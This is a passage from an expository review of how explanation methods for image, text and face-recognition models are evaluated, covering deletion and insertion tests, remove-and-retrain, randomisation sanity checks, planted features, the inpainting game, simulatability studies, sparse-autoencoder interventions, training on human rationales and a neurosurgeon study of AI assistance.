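The test of faithfulness was not very sensitive, however. LRP usually gave the most weight to words in the instructions, such as the question, but the comparison covered only words in the text, so hiding the ones LRP chose there had a limited effect. The researchers also had to restrict the self-explanations of the film reviews, because the models at first named about 80% of the words, while people had marked about 30%. A more sensitive test might separate methods that looked equally faithful here, and it could still favour the self-explanations.

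The self-explanations' resemblance to human rationales is unsurprising, because language models learn from human-written text, including many explanations of why a review is favourable. A model could name "wonderful" because people usually give that kind of reason, regardless of what determined its answer. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same possibility about people and proposed comparing a person's report with an outsider's guess.

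Brandl and Eberle's experiment happens to include such a comparison. The people who marked words in the reviews and articles knew nothing about how the models worked. Hiding the words they had marked reduced the models' confidence about as much as hiding the words the models had named. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the self-explanations gave no clear sign that the models had special access to their own reasons.

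## Testing an explanation against the model

Brandl and Eberle hid the words that a model had output as its reasons and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Nobody had to judge whether the words were good reasons. Several similar tests for images also avoid the problems of human rationales, but they have other problems, mostly because it is hard to change only one thing about a picture or a model.

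### Deleting and inserting pixels

The most popular tests are deletion and insertion. In deletion, software ranks a picture's pixels by their importance in a saliency map, replaces the most important ones a few per cent at a time, and records the model's score for its answer after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve. If the map ranks the pixels that the model needs highest, the curve falls quickly and the area is small. Insertion starts with a blank picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is better. Deletion is roughly the machine counterpart of Bubbles, except that the map determines which pixels are hidden.

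Researchers still rely on these tests. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies them to models that reason in words about pictures. It keeps each model's written response fixed so that every explanation method explains the same response.

Software cannot remove a pixel from a picture, because the model needs a value in every position. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods on one network, replacing pixels with zeros, noise, average colours or shuffled pieces of the picture. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

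Which explanation does best can depend on how the test changes the pixels. Suppose a model's score for a two-pixel picture is 3a + b, where a and b are the brightness of the pixels, and in one picture a = 1 and b = 5. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second seems more important. Shifting the first pixel changes the score three times as much as shifting the second by the same amount, so by this test the first seems more important. A plain gradient map gives the pixels 3 and 1, while a map of gradient times input gives them 3 and 5. Both maps describe the model correctly, but the gradient map does better when pixels are shifted, and gradient times input does better when they are set to zero. Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models in general.

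Insertion ranked maps more consistently than deletion across 11 kinds of replacement, but this was because about 80% of its score accumulated while the pictures were still very unlike the training data. The maps that scored best were therefore those that most quickly made the pictures resemble the training data. Deletion's score came mostly from fairly normal pictures, but its rankings varied more with the kind of replacement.

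None of the usual replacements both removed information and kept the pictures familiar. With most of them, the model still classified a picture with high confidence when it consisted entirely of replacement pixels. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement for each model, which eases the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the pictures, so the pictures' unfamiliar look probably caused much of the original drop.

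Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), uses this idea to compare explanation methods. The researchers make a saliency map for every training and test picture, replace the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels ranked most important by the map, and train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. A better method should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

An artificial dataset shows the advantage of retraining. Only four of its 16 features contained information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed features using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 had been removed.

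Three common methods (plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients) did no better on photographs than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from several noisy copies of a picture, did much better.

However, ROAR tests new networks rather than the one the map describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the results are still meaningful. They are right when accuracy falls, because if new networks can't match the original without certain pixels, the original probably used something in those pixels. Unchanged accuracy shows much less, because the new networks may have learned to use a different cue. If a company removed the stamps from its staff photographs and retrained its classifier, the new model could learn to use faces and stay accurate. A map that correctly highlighted the stamps for the old model would then appear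 worthless. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of a dataset's key features than a measure of a particular model.

Removing pixels can also add information. Suppose a method outlines the ears in every photograph of a cat. Removing those pixels leaves two triangular holes, and a new network can recognise cats by the holes. The method could then score lower because it marked the right pixels so precisely. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes earlier studies that found this kind of leak.

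The smoothness of a map can also affect its ROAR score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), one method scored slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps. Smoothing the method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking methods by ROAR alone can mislead, and recommends reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores.

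### Randomising the model

Another approach is to change the model instead of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. They made a new saliency map after each step. By the end, none of the learned weights remained, so a map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed completely.

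Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights. Those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, were soon scrambled, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. A viewer could easily have mistaken that map for a sensible explanation.

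Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned nothing general about what the pictures showed. For handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

The maps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model. This helps explain why such maps look convincing, because they follow the shape of the object, as people expect an explanation to do.

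Failing the randomisation test is strong evidence against a method, since the same map cannot explain both a trained network and a useless one. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favour, because a program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless speckles would also pass, as its speckles would change whenever the weights did. The test can therefore rule out some methods but cannot show which of the remaining ones is most faithful.

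### Tests that rank methods differently

These tests often give conflicting results about which methods are good. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) compares the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which measures how well a map matches the effect of covering parts of the picture. The table combines the paper's results with those from Adebayo and colleagues and from Hooker and colleagues.

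| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Occlusion test | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Much worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |
| Guided Backprop | Hardly changes | Much better than the other two | No better than random |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Much worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |

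Guided Backprop fails one test but outperforms the other methods on occlusion. These results can be compatible because a program that traces edges ignores the model, but most models need edges to recognise objects, so covering those edges impairs recognition. Guided Backprop may do well on occlusion for much the same reason that a fixed map of the image centre gets a good overlap score. If so, it would be least reliable for a model that uses something unexpected, which is when an explanation is most needed.

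The disagreement extends beyond these three methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Tomsett and colleagues found the method ranked highest by one measure of faithfulness was often ranked lowest by another. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that deletion, insertion, ROAR and a variant of ROAR rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

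Even with a single measure, a ranking of explanation methods may not hold for another network. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) applied 13 methods to eight image networks and scored them with the pointing game, using a box around the object as the target. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order. Grad-CAM ranked first on several networks and last on one.

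The choice of score also affected the results. On one network, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box in every picture, although random points did so 61% of the time. The share of the map that fell on the object itself was only 51% for Grad-CAM, compared with 18% for a random map. These results show that a method's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another, but they cannot show which method is most faithful, because both scores use the location of the object as the standard.

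The practical lesson is to use several tests and report their settings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which develops maps specifically to do well on insertion and deletion, evaluates them with two kinds of replacement for this reason. It also tests how the maps respond to noise and to damage to the model. But when scores conflict, reporting more of them does not settle which to believe. Testing on a case where the correct explanation is known in advance helps to decide.

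### Planted features

Experimenters can create such a case by planting a feature. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a dataset with a small grey patch in a random corner of every picture. The shade of grey matches the label exactly in the training pictures but is unrelated to it in the test pictures. A model that has learned to rely on the patch does well in training and badly in the test, and a faithful saliency map of that model should highlight the patch.

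The second set of pictures is essential because a model may ignore a planted feature. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training recordings and checked which ones the models had learned to use. In three of the four cases where a model had learned a shortcut, the paper's method clearly described the planted sound. In the fourth, it reported a continuous sound when the correct answer was wind. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. Without those models in the test, a method that always reported a shortcut would score well.

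Experimenters can also build the model by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models whose correct importance scores follow from a formula. Even these scores depend on a comparison value for each input, much as deletion depends on the replacement pixels. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* similarly defines a feature's importance by the effect of intervening on it. For vision models, Nishankar and colleagues list two benchmarks with artificial pictures, CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds. CLEVR-XAI covers only convolutional networks, an older design. FunnyBirds also covers the original vision transformer, a newer design, but not its many variants.

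The main weakness is that a method that works on planted features may not work on natural ones. A grey patch is small and easy to separate from the rest of the picture. A model that recognises a face from skin texture uses evidence spread over the whole face, and one that detects a collapsed lung may use the absence of a normal pattern. A method could find every patch and still describe these models badly. Failing to find a patch is more informative, since a method that misses an easy case is unlikely to succeed on harder ones.

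Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, came closer to natural evidence by using ordinary text. Their models had to decide whether a passage contained the answer to a question. When it did, the correct explanation was the sentence with the answer, because deleting it would make the question unanswerable, so no annotator had to choose the important words. The researchers still checked the models and found that removing the answer sentence lowered confidence much more than removing everything else. Few questions about photographs have such a clearly defined answer, but a question about faces can be made to have one.

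### The inpainting game

*Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) introduces a test for face matchers called the inpainting game. The researchers took 561 photographs of 95 people and defined eight regions of the face, such as the nose, mouth and eyebrows. Software then made eight altered copies of each photograph, each with a different region erased and filled with newly generated features. Each of the 4,488 copies, or "doppelgangers", is identical to its original outside that one region.

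The explanation method receives three pictures. The probe is an ordinary photograph of a person, the mate is another photograph of the same person, and the non-mate is a doppelganger made from the mate. The method has to mark the parts of the probe that make the matcher rate the mate as a closer match than the non-mate.

The game only makes sense if the matcher identifies the doppelganger as a different person. The researchers therefore kept a set of three pictures only if the matcher recognised the original probe as the original person and a doppelganger of the probe, altered in the same region, as the new person. Most alterations were too slight to meet this condition. For one matcher, ResNet-101, 543 of the 3,648 sets (about 15%) remained.

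Scoring uses the altered probe, which the explanation method never sees.

1. The software marks the pixels with the highest importance scores in the map.
2. It replaces those pixels in the original probe with the corresponding pixels from the altered probe.
3. The matcher decides whether the blended face is the original person or the doppelganger.
4. The software lowers the threshold, so that it marks more pixels, and repeats the process.

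If the marked pixels include enough of the altered region, the blended face becomes the doppelganger. A map that marked everything would always succeed, so the researchers also count marked pixels outside the altered region as false alarms. The table shows how often the identity flipped when false alarms covered 1% or 5% of the unaltered pixels.

| Method | ResNet-101, 1% | ResNet-101, 5% | LightCNN, 1% | LightCNN, 5% |
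|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 44% | 82% | 20% | 59% |
| Subtree EBP | 27% | 79% | 25% | 64% |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 17% | 58% | 14% | 56% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13% | 45% | 12% | 53% |
| EBP | 14% | 63% | 3% | 31% |

DISE hides small patches of the probe and measures how the match changes. The other methods trace activity back through the network. Williford and colleagues developed the two most successful methods, DISE and Subtree EBP, alongside the game. They found that DISE scored higher in the game when it blurred patches instead of greying them out, so they may have partly tuned DISE to this test.

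On ResNet-101, Subtree EBP flipped the identity in 94% of the eyebrow cases at the 5% false-alarm limit but in only 6.5% at the 1% limit, where DISE flipped it in 72%. Williford and colleagues explain that Subtree EBP cannot separate eyebrows from eyes because the network does not represent them separately.

No step of the game requires anyone to judge which parts of a face matter. If the mate and the non-mate differ only in the nose, and the matcher gives them different scores against the same probe, the change to the nose must have caused the difference, even if everyone who looked at the pictures believed that the eyes were decisive. The game also does not assume that the whole nose matters, so a map that marks only the tip succeeds if replacing the tip is enough to change the matcher's output.

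The standard is imperfect because the alteration is in the mate's photograph, while the map describes the probe. The matcher compares embeddings of whole faces, so some of the evidence against the new nose could come from elsewhere in the probe, such as skin texture on the cheeks. A faithful map that marked the cheeks would then lose points. The selection rule limits this problem by requiring that changing the probe's nose be enough to change its identity, but it does not prove that the cheeks contribute nothing.

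Like the planted patch, the game is easier than ordinary cases. Two real strangers differ all over the face, so a method that can find one replaced nose may not be able to explain how a matcher tells them apart.

### Testing maps of ordinary face pairs

In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) object that a matcher normally compares two photographs, not three, and that building an inpainting dataset means altering thousands of pictures. They instead adapt deletion and insertion to ordinary face pairs. They hide the pixels marked as most important in each map, or show only those pixels, and record how often the matcher is still right. They test matching and non-matching pairs separately.

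They also developed CorrRISE, which applies 1,000 random masks, each containing ten small squares, to one photograph. It then calculates the correlation between each pixel's visibility and the matcher's similarity score for the two faces. A positive correlation marks a region that raises the score, and a negative one marks a region that lowers it. As a sanity check, the researchers gave the matcher random weights, and CorrRISE's maps became meaningless, as they should.

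The table compares four methods on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of face photographs. Better methods score lower on deletion and higher on insertion.

| Method | Matching pairs, deletion | Matching pairs, insertion | Non-matching pairs, deletion | Non-matching pairs, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrRISE | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |
| xFace | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
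| FGGB | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |
| xSSAB | 27.02 | 83.69 | 48.06 | 93.41 |

CorrRISE was the best method for matching pairs and the worst for non-matching ones. CorrRISE and xFace both work by hiding parts of a face. Lu and colleagues explain that when two faces already have a low similarity score, hiding part of one hardly changes it, so these methods have little to measure. FGGB and xSSAB use gradients and do not depend on large changes in the score. A method that explains accepted pairs well may therefore be a poor choice for an investigator who wants to know why a matcher rejected a pair.

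A test that hides pixels may favour methods that also hide pixels. This may account for some of CorrRISE's success on matching pairs, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of test ranked CorrRISE last on non-matching pairs.

Lu and colleagues then modified CorrRISE to copy parts of one face onto the other as well as hide them. On the non-matching pairs, the new version ranked first on the insertion test, with a score of 93.60, and third on the deletion test, with 63.65. Although both tests use the same maps and matcher, they rank different methods first.

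The framework also covers identification, in which a matcher searches a database for the person in a photograph. The researchers make maps for the five most similar faces in the database, average the maps of the searched photograph, and delete that photograph's most important pixels. They then record how often the matcher still puts the right person first. CorrRISE again did best, but by small margins. Its deletion score was 14.30, against 14.67 for FGGB.

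### Face matchers under pressure

Experimenters can learn what a face matcher depends on without using a saliency map. In *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018) borrowed a procedure that psychologists use on people. They made faces gradually harder to recognise, for example by blurring them, covering them or lowering the contrast, and recorded when each matcher began to fail.

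The researchers first removed anyone a matcher already confused with someone else, so that later mistakes would come from the alteration. They then altered each photograph in 200 steps and plotted the share of people the matcher still identified at each step. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the plot shows how much a photograph can be blurred or darkened before the matcher fails.

Two of the matchers, FaceNet and OpenFace, were attempts to reproduce the same Google system. FaceNet was more accurate on LFW (99.2% against 92.92%), but it failed much sooner in nearly all the experiments. The researchers found that FaceNet's developers had left out difficult training photographs, such as those with partly covered faces. They consider this the most likely cause of its earlier failures, though the two systems also differed in design.

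In another experiment, the researchers gradually closed the eyes of computer-generated faces. Three of the five matchers got much worse, while the other two were unaffected. This is good evidence that the three relied on something around the eyes. If an explanation method's maps for one of those three never highlighted the eyes, there would be reason to doubt the method.

The results, however, describe how a matcher generally behaves, not why it accepted a particular pair. A matcher that usually makes mistakes when people blink might still recognise one man by his beard. The experimenters also tested only the alterations they thought of, so a matcher could depend on a cue they never altered.

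Fourteen people did a similar task, choosing which of three faces matched one they had just seen. They did better than the matchers on some alterations and worse on others. The study compared only accuracy and did not ask people for their reasons, so it did not depend on whether they could report what they had used to decide.

### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability also measures people's performance instead of their reasons. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. Participants see pictures with the model's answers and explanations, then predict its answers to new or altered pictures. A control group does the same without the explanations. If the first group predicts better, its members have learned something about the model from the explanations.

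This test gives the right result for the stamp classifier. People who have seen maps that highlight the stamp will correctly predict "staff" for a stamped photograph of a stranger, while people who have seen maps that highlight faces will probably predict "visitor". The stamp maps are more useful, even though their overlap score was 0. Participants do not need to think that a stamp is a good reason to label someone as staff, or know how they themselves recognise a colleague.

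The design has to prevent explanations from revealing the model's answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. If participants saw such explanations during the test, they could use them to guess the model's answers without learning anything about how it works. Showing explanations only during practice avoids this. The new pictures should also include some that the model gets wrong in surprising ways, because on ordinary pictures people can predict an accurate model's answers just by giving the right answer themselves.

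*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that three measures of faithfulness, including deletion and insertion, were poor predictors of how much a method's maps helped people. On ImageNet photographs, none of the methods helped people more than having no explanation.

One likely reason the maps did not help on ImageNet is that the important regions for the two possible answers looked more alike there than on the datasets where maps did help. A map that highlights a dog's head does not show whether the model used the ears or the fur. The map could correctly locate the region the model used and still not help people predict the model's next answer.

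Poor results on simulatability may therefore mean that the map is wrong about the model, or that it is right but too vague for people to use. Dembinsky and colleagues consider tests with people the gold standard for whether explanations help their users, but recommend keeping these tests separate from tests of faithfulness. Good results are easier to interpret, because a map that helps people predict a model's behaviour in situations where they would otherwise be wrong must contain some true information about the model.

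### Intervening inside the network

A map of locations is not enough to tell whether a model used a dog's ears or its fur. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature that might represent blue plumage on a bird. Researchers can suppress such a feature and see whether the model still names the same species. Grad-CAM can suggest that the model used the wing, but it offers no natural way to test whether the wing's colour mattered.

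Suppressing a feature leaves the picture intact, which is an advantage over deleting pixels, but researchers still need to find out what the feature responds to. They usually look at where in the picture the feature is most active. This can mislead them because a vision transformer moves information between distant parts of the picture, so a feature can be active in one place because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests this by inserting parts of a picture one at a time. The parts that an explanation method identified as causes restored a feature's activity much more effectively than the parts where the feature was most active.

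The choice of which features to suppress matters just as much. Researchers often pick features whose activity correlates with the behaviour they want to explain. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared this approach with using gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention. They switched off single features and checked whether the model's output moved in the predicted direction. Among features that had any effect, the gradient estimates were right in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, a simple model fitted to the correlations, were right in only 17–35%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

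A feature that matches a known correct answer can fail in the same way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model whose true features are known. In one setting, every feature the autoencoder found pointed in the direction of a true one. This match was only a correlation, because a feature can point in the right direction yet stay inactive when the thing it stands for is present. Only switching features on and off could show whether they affected the output.

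Interventions can also mislead. In a check on another toy model, a feature matched the true one but pointed the opposite way. When the experimenters tried to turn it up, they pushed the output below zero, and the model sets negative outputs to zero. The measured effect was exactly zero, so a researcher who had tried only that intervention would have wrongly concluded that the feature didn't affect the output.

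## What agreement with people can be used for

A developer who has tested an explanation method in these ways has some reason to trust its maps, and can learn from where they differ from human rationales. If the method describes the model well, a difference means that the model and the annotator relied on different evidence. Developers can use these differences to look for shortcuts, and can train models to avoid them. Many also hope that explanations that make sense to people will help them decide when to accept a model's answer, but this has proved harder.

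### Finding shortcuts

Suppose a faithful map shows that a face matcher relies partly on the background behind people's heads, but annotators marked only the faces. The training photographs of each person may all come from the same room, which would make the background a shortcut. But people also overlook good evidence, such as when novices neglect ears. We cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the model has found a shortcut or a useful cue that people miss.

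A developer can often find out by covering the cue in two sets of photographs, one that resembles the training data and one that lacks the suspected coincidence, for example because each person appears in several rooms. The invented figures below show the percentage of pairs that each of two matchers gets right.

| Cue the matcher relies on | Original photographs, cue visible | Original photographs, cue covered | New photographs, cue visible | New photographs, cue covered |
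|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 98% | 86% | 70% | 85% |
| Ears | 97% | 89% | 95% | 88% |

On the original photographs, covering either cue lowers accuracy, which shows only that the matchers use both. On the new photographs, covering the background raises accuracy by 15 points, because the background now misleads the matcher. Covering the ears still lowers accuracy by 7 points, so the ears were useful evidence, even though the annotators left them out.

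New pictures reveal a shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the right answer in them. Suppose a model detects a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The tube would predict the diagnosis in every hospital, so testing the model on X-rays from a new hospital would not reveal the problem, but testing it on X-rays of untreated patients would. Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on what the model is for. Hair is good evidence of identity when two photographs were taken on the same afternoon, but not when they were taken ten years apart.

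Teaching people the cue is another way to check that it is real. Novices who learned to rely on ears and facial marks became better at matching new faces, which would be very unlikely if ears were useful only in one network's training data. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence against the cue, since a cue can be real but too subtle for people to see.

Most mismatches may have more ordinary causes, such as an annotator who stopped marking too early. Suppose a model relies on a stamp in 50 of 1,000 pictures. If 90% of those pictures and 10% of the rest show a large mismatch, the developer has 45 + 95 = 140 pictures to check, only about a third of which involve the stamp. Looking at all 140 together helps, because a stamp is much easier to notice when it recurs in 45 pictures than when it appears in one.

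Comparing regions also misses any shortcut inside the region that people marked. If each person in the training data wears the same glasses in every photograph, a matcher may learn to recognise the glasses. Its maps will highlight the area around the eyes, which annotators are likely to mark too. The developer would have to swap the glasses between people to discover the problem.

In experiments, explanations have had mixed success at revealing known shortcuts. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes tests by Adebayo and colleagues on five image-classification tasks, in which three forms of explanation revealed misleading cues only some of the time. In another experiment with models that detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, only two of six explanation methods were highly sensitive to a known misleading cue. Failing to find a shortcut in an audit is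 therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

### Training a model to use the marked parts

A developer who finds a shortcut can try to train it away. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is higher when the model's answers are worse. The developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model relies on parts outside the human rationale. One simple version is

L = L(label) + λ × Σ (1 − rᵢ) gᵢ²

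Here L(label) is the ordinary loss for wrong or uncertain answers. For each pixel i, rᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked it and 0 otherwise, and gᵢ is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model is to a small change in that pixel. Marked pixels therefore add nothing to the penalty. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced a loss of this kind in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017).

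Suppose one model relies on a stamp. Its label loss is 0.10, and its gradient is 2 at one stamp pixel and 0 at every other unmarked pixel. A second model ignores the stamp and has a label loss of 0.15 and no penalty. If λ is 0.05, the first model's total loss is 0.10 + 0.05 × 2² = 0.30, so training favours the second model. If λ is 0.01, the first model's total loss is 0.14, so training favours the first model.

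A model can also avoid this penalty while still relying on the stamp. If the stamp affects the answer only by being above or below a certain brightness, small changes to a bright stamp do nothing and the gradient is zero, but covering the stamp would still change the answer. The developer should therefore test the trained model by covering parts of the input, not by checking its gradients, which the training has altered.

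Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, leave explanation methods out of the loss for a similar reason, since they do not want to teach a model to manipulate the explanation. Their loss is

L = w₁ × L(label) + w₂ × L(rationale), where w₁ + w₂ = 1

To calculate L(rationale), they give the model only the words that people marked, then several random selections of words from the same text. If s is the model's score for the correct label, then

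L(rationale) = −ln [e^s(marked) / (e^s(marked) + Σ e^s(random))]

With one random selection, this loss is 0.69 if the marked and random words get the same score. It falls to 0.13 if the marked words score 2 and the random words score 0. Training therefore pushes the model to find more support for the label in the marked words than in others.

Resck and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy, because a few marked words are unlike the full texts the model has to classify. They trained models with many different weightings of accuracy and plausibility, and kept those for which no other model was better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Developers can then see how much accuracy they would lose for each gain in plausibility. Explanations became considerably more plausible, with a small and sometimes negligible loss of accuracy. However, most of the models were small, and all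 classified text.

In vision, some reported effects on accuracy are positive. The network that Fel and colleagues trained on ClickMe maps, for example, gained about 4%. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, the 2025 work with the grey patches, penalises reliance on parts marked as irrelevant. It also requires the explanation to stay stable when the picture changes slightly, which should make flattening the gradients a less effective way to avoid the penalty. It reports about 20% fewer mistakes than earlier methods of this kind.

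Whether a developer sees a gain or a loss depends heavily on the test pictures. In the invented example of the two matchers, the model that stops using the background loses 12 points on the original photographs and gains 15 on the new ones. A developer who tested only the original photographs would conclude that the rationales had harmed the model, even though they had removed its reliance on the background, as the developer wanted.

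Penalizing a model for using evidence outside a human rationale does harm when the rationale leaves out valid evidence. If people circled only the boats in images, the penalty would discourage the model from using the water. Rationales from novices might likewise discourage a face-matching model from using ears.

Developers might do better with information from people who are unusually good at the task. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (Dunn, Varela and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces look at more informative parts of a face. It used eye-tracking records from 37 super-recognisers and 68 typical viewers, who had studied each face for five seconds. In most conditions, viewers saw the face through a spotlight that followed their gaze and showed 12% to 60% of it at a time.

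The researchers reconstructed what each viewer had seen by blurring the picture more with distance from the points where the viewer had looked. They also made versions using the same number of randomly chosen points. Nine existing face-recognition networks then compared each reconstruction with an ordinary photograph of either the same person with a different expression or a similar-looking stranger.

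The networks were most accurate with what super-recognisers had sampled, less accurate with what typical viewers had sampled, and least accurate with the random points. The advantage of super-recognisers over typical viewers was small. In the statistical model, this advantage multiplied AUC / (1 − AUC) by 1.21, which would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.83. The confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 1.48, so the true advantage could be close to zero. After Dunn and colleagues adjusted for super-recognisers seeing more of the face, the advantage was even smaller, but the statistical evidence for it was stronger.

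This study avoids the problem of introspection, because nobody had to say which features they used. But the researchers did not train any network on gaze, so the study cannot show that such training would help. They suggest it mainly as a way to build more realistic models of human face perception. The networks also did better as the spotlight revealed more of the face, so strictly penalizing a network for using anything that skilled viewers had not looked at could remove useful information.

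### Deciding when to accept the model's answer

People who use a model often have to choose between its answer and their own. An explanation could help if it looked convincing when the model was right and odd when it was wrong. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proves two theorems about when such explanations make a person and an AI together more accurate than either alone.

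Suppose the AI is right 88% of the time and the person 80%, and their mistakes are independent. For each case, the person either accepts the AI's answer or uses their own.

| How often the person accepts the AI's answer | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often either way | 70% | 70% | 85.6% |
| More often when it is right | 90% | 40% | 92.0% |

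If the person accepts 70% of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and uses their own for the other 30%, the team's accuracy is 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 80% = 85.6%. Any such mixture is a weighted average of 88% and 80%, so it cannot exceed 88%. By the first theorem, relying on plausibility cannot make the team more accurate than its better member if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. Making every explanation more convincing would only move the team closer to 88%, which it could reach by always accepting the AI's answer.

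In the second row, the person's choices contain information about the AI's mistakes. When the AI is right, the team is right if the person accepts the answer (90%) or rejects it but gets the case right anyway (10% × 80%). When the AI is wrong, the team is right only if the person rejects the answer and gets the case right (60% × 80%). Together that makes

0.88 × (0.90 + 0.08) + 0.12 × 0.48 = 0.862 + 0.058 = 0.92

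The second theorem shows that, in general, the team beats the AI only if the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. Here the person corrects 0.12 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 5.8% of all cases, and spoils 0.88 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 1.8%. The difference is the team's four-point gain over the AI, which plausibility can produce only if it tracks correctness.

The theorems assume, however, that only the explanation affects how readily the person accepts an answer. A person who knows when to doubt their own judgment can do well without an explanation. Suppose the person is sure about 60% of cases and gets 96% of those right, but gets only 56% of the others right, for the same overall accuracy of 80%. The AI gets 88% of each group right. If the person keeps their own answer when sure and otherwise takes the AI's, the team scores 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 88% = 92.8%. Developers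 should therefore compare an explanation with simpler help, such as advice to rely on the AI only when unsure.

### What 35 neurosurgeons did

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested this kind of teamwork with 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training. The doctors judged from brain scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind, or a lower-grade glioma, and 29 of them completed all 25 scans. For each scan, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and answered again. They then saw a heatmap, gave a final answer, and rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment.

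The doctors averaged 82.5% alone, 87.7% after seeing the AI's answer and 88.5% after seeing the heatmap. The AI scored 88.0%. Seeing the AI's answers clearly helped, but the heatmaps made no reliable difference, and the doctors did not reliably beat the AI. Jin and colleagues had chosen the heatmap method because it was the most faithful of 16 on a test that removes important pixels, not because its maps were the most convincing.

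The AI was wrong on only three scans, and these were the ones where a good explanation would have been most valuable.

| Scan the AI got wrong | Average rating of the heatmap | Doctors right alone | Right after the AI's answer | Right after the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.7 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| B | 5.1 | 25 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| C | 4.1 | 25 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

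On scans B and C, the AI's wrong answer led eight doctors to abandon a correct one. The heatmaps then produced a net gain of two correct answers on one scan and a net loss of one on the other. Scan A could not have shown any benefit from rejecting the AI, because every doctor had made the same mistake. The researchers also question that scan's official label, so the answer may not have been a mistake.

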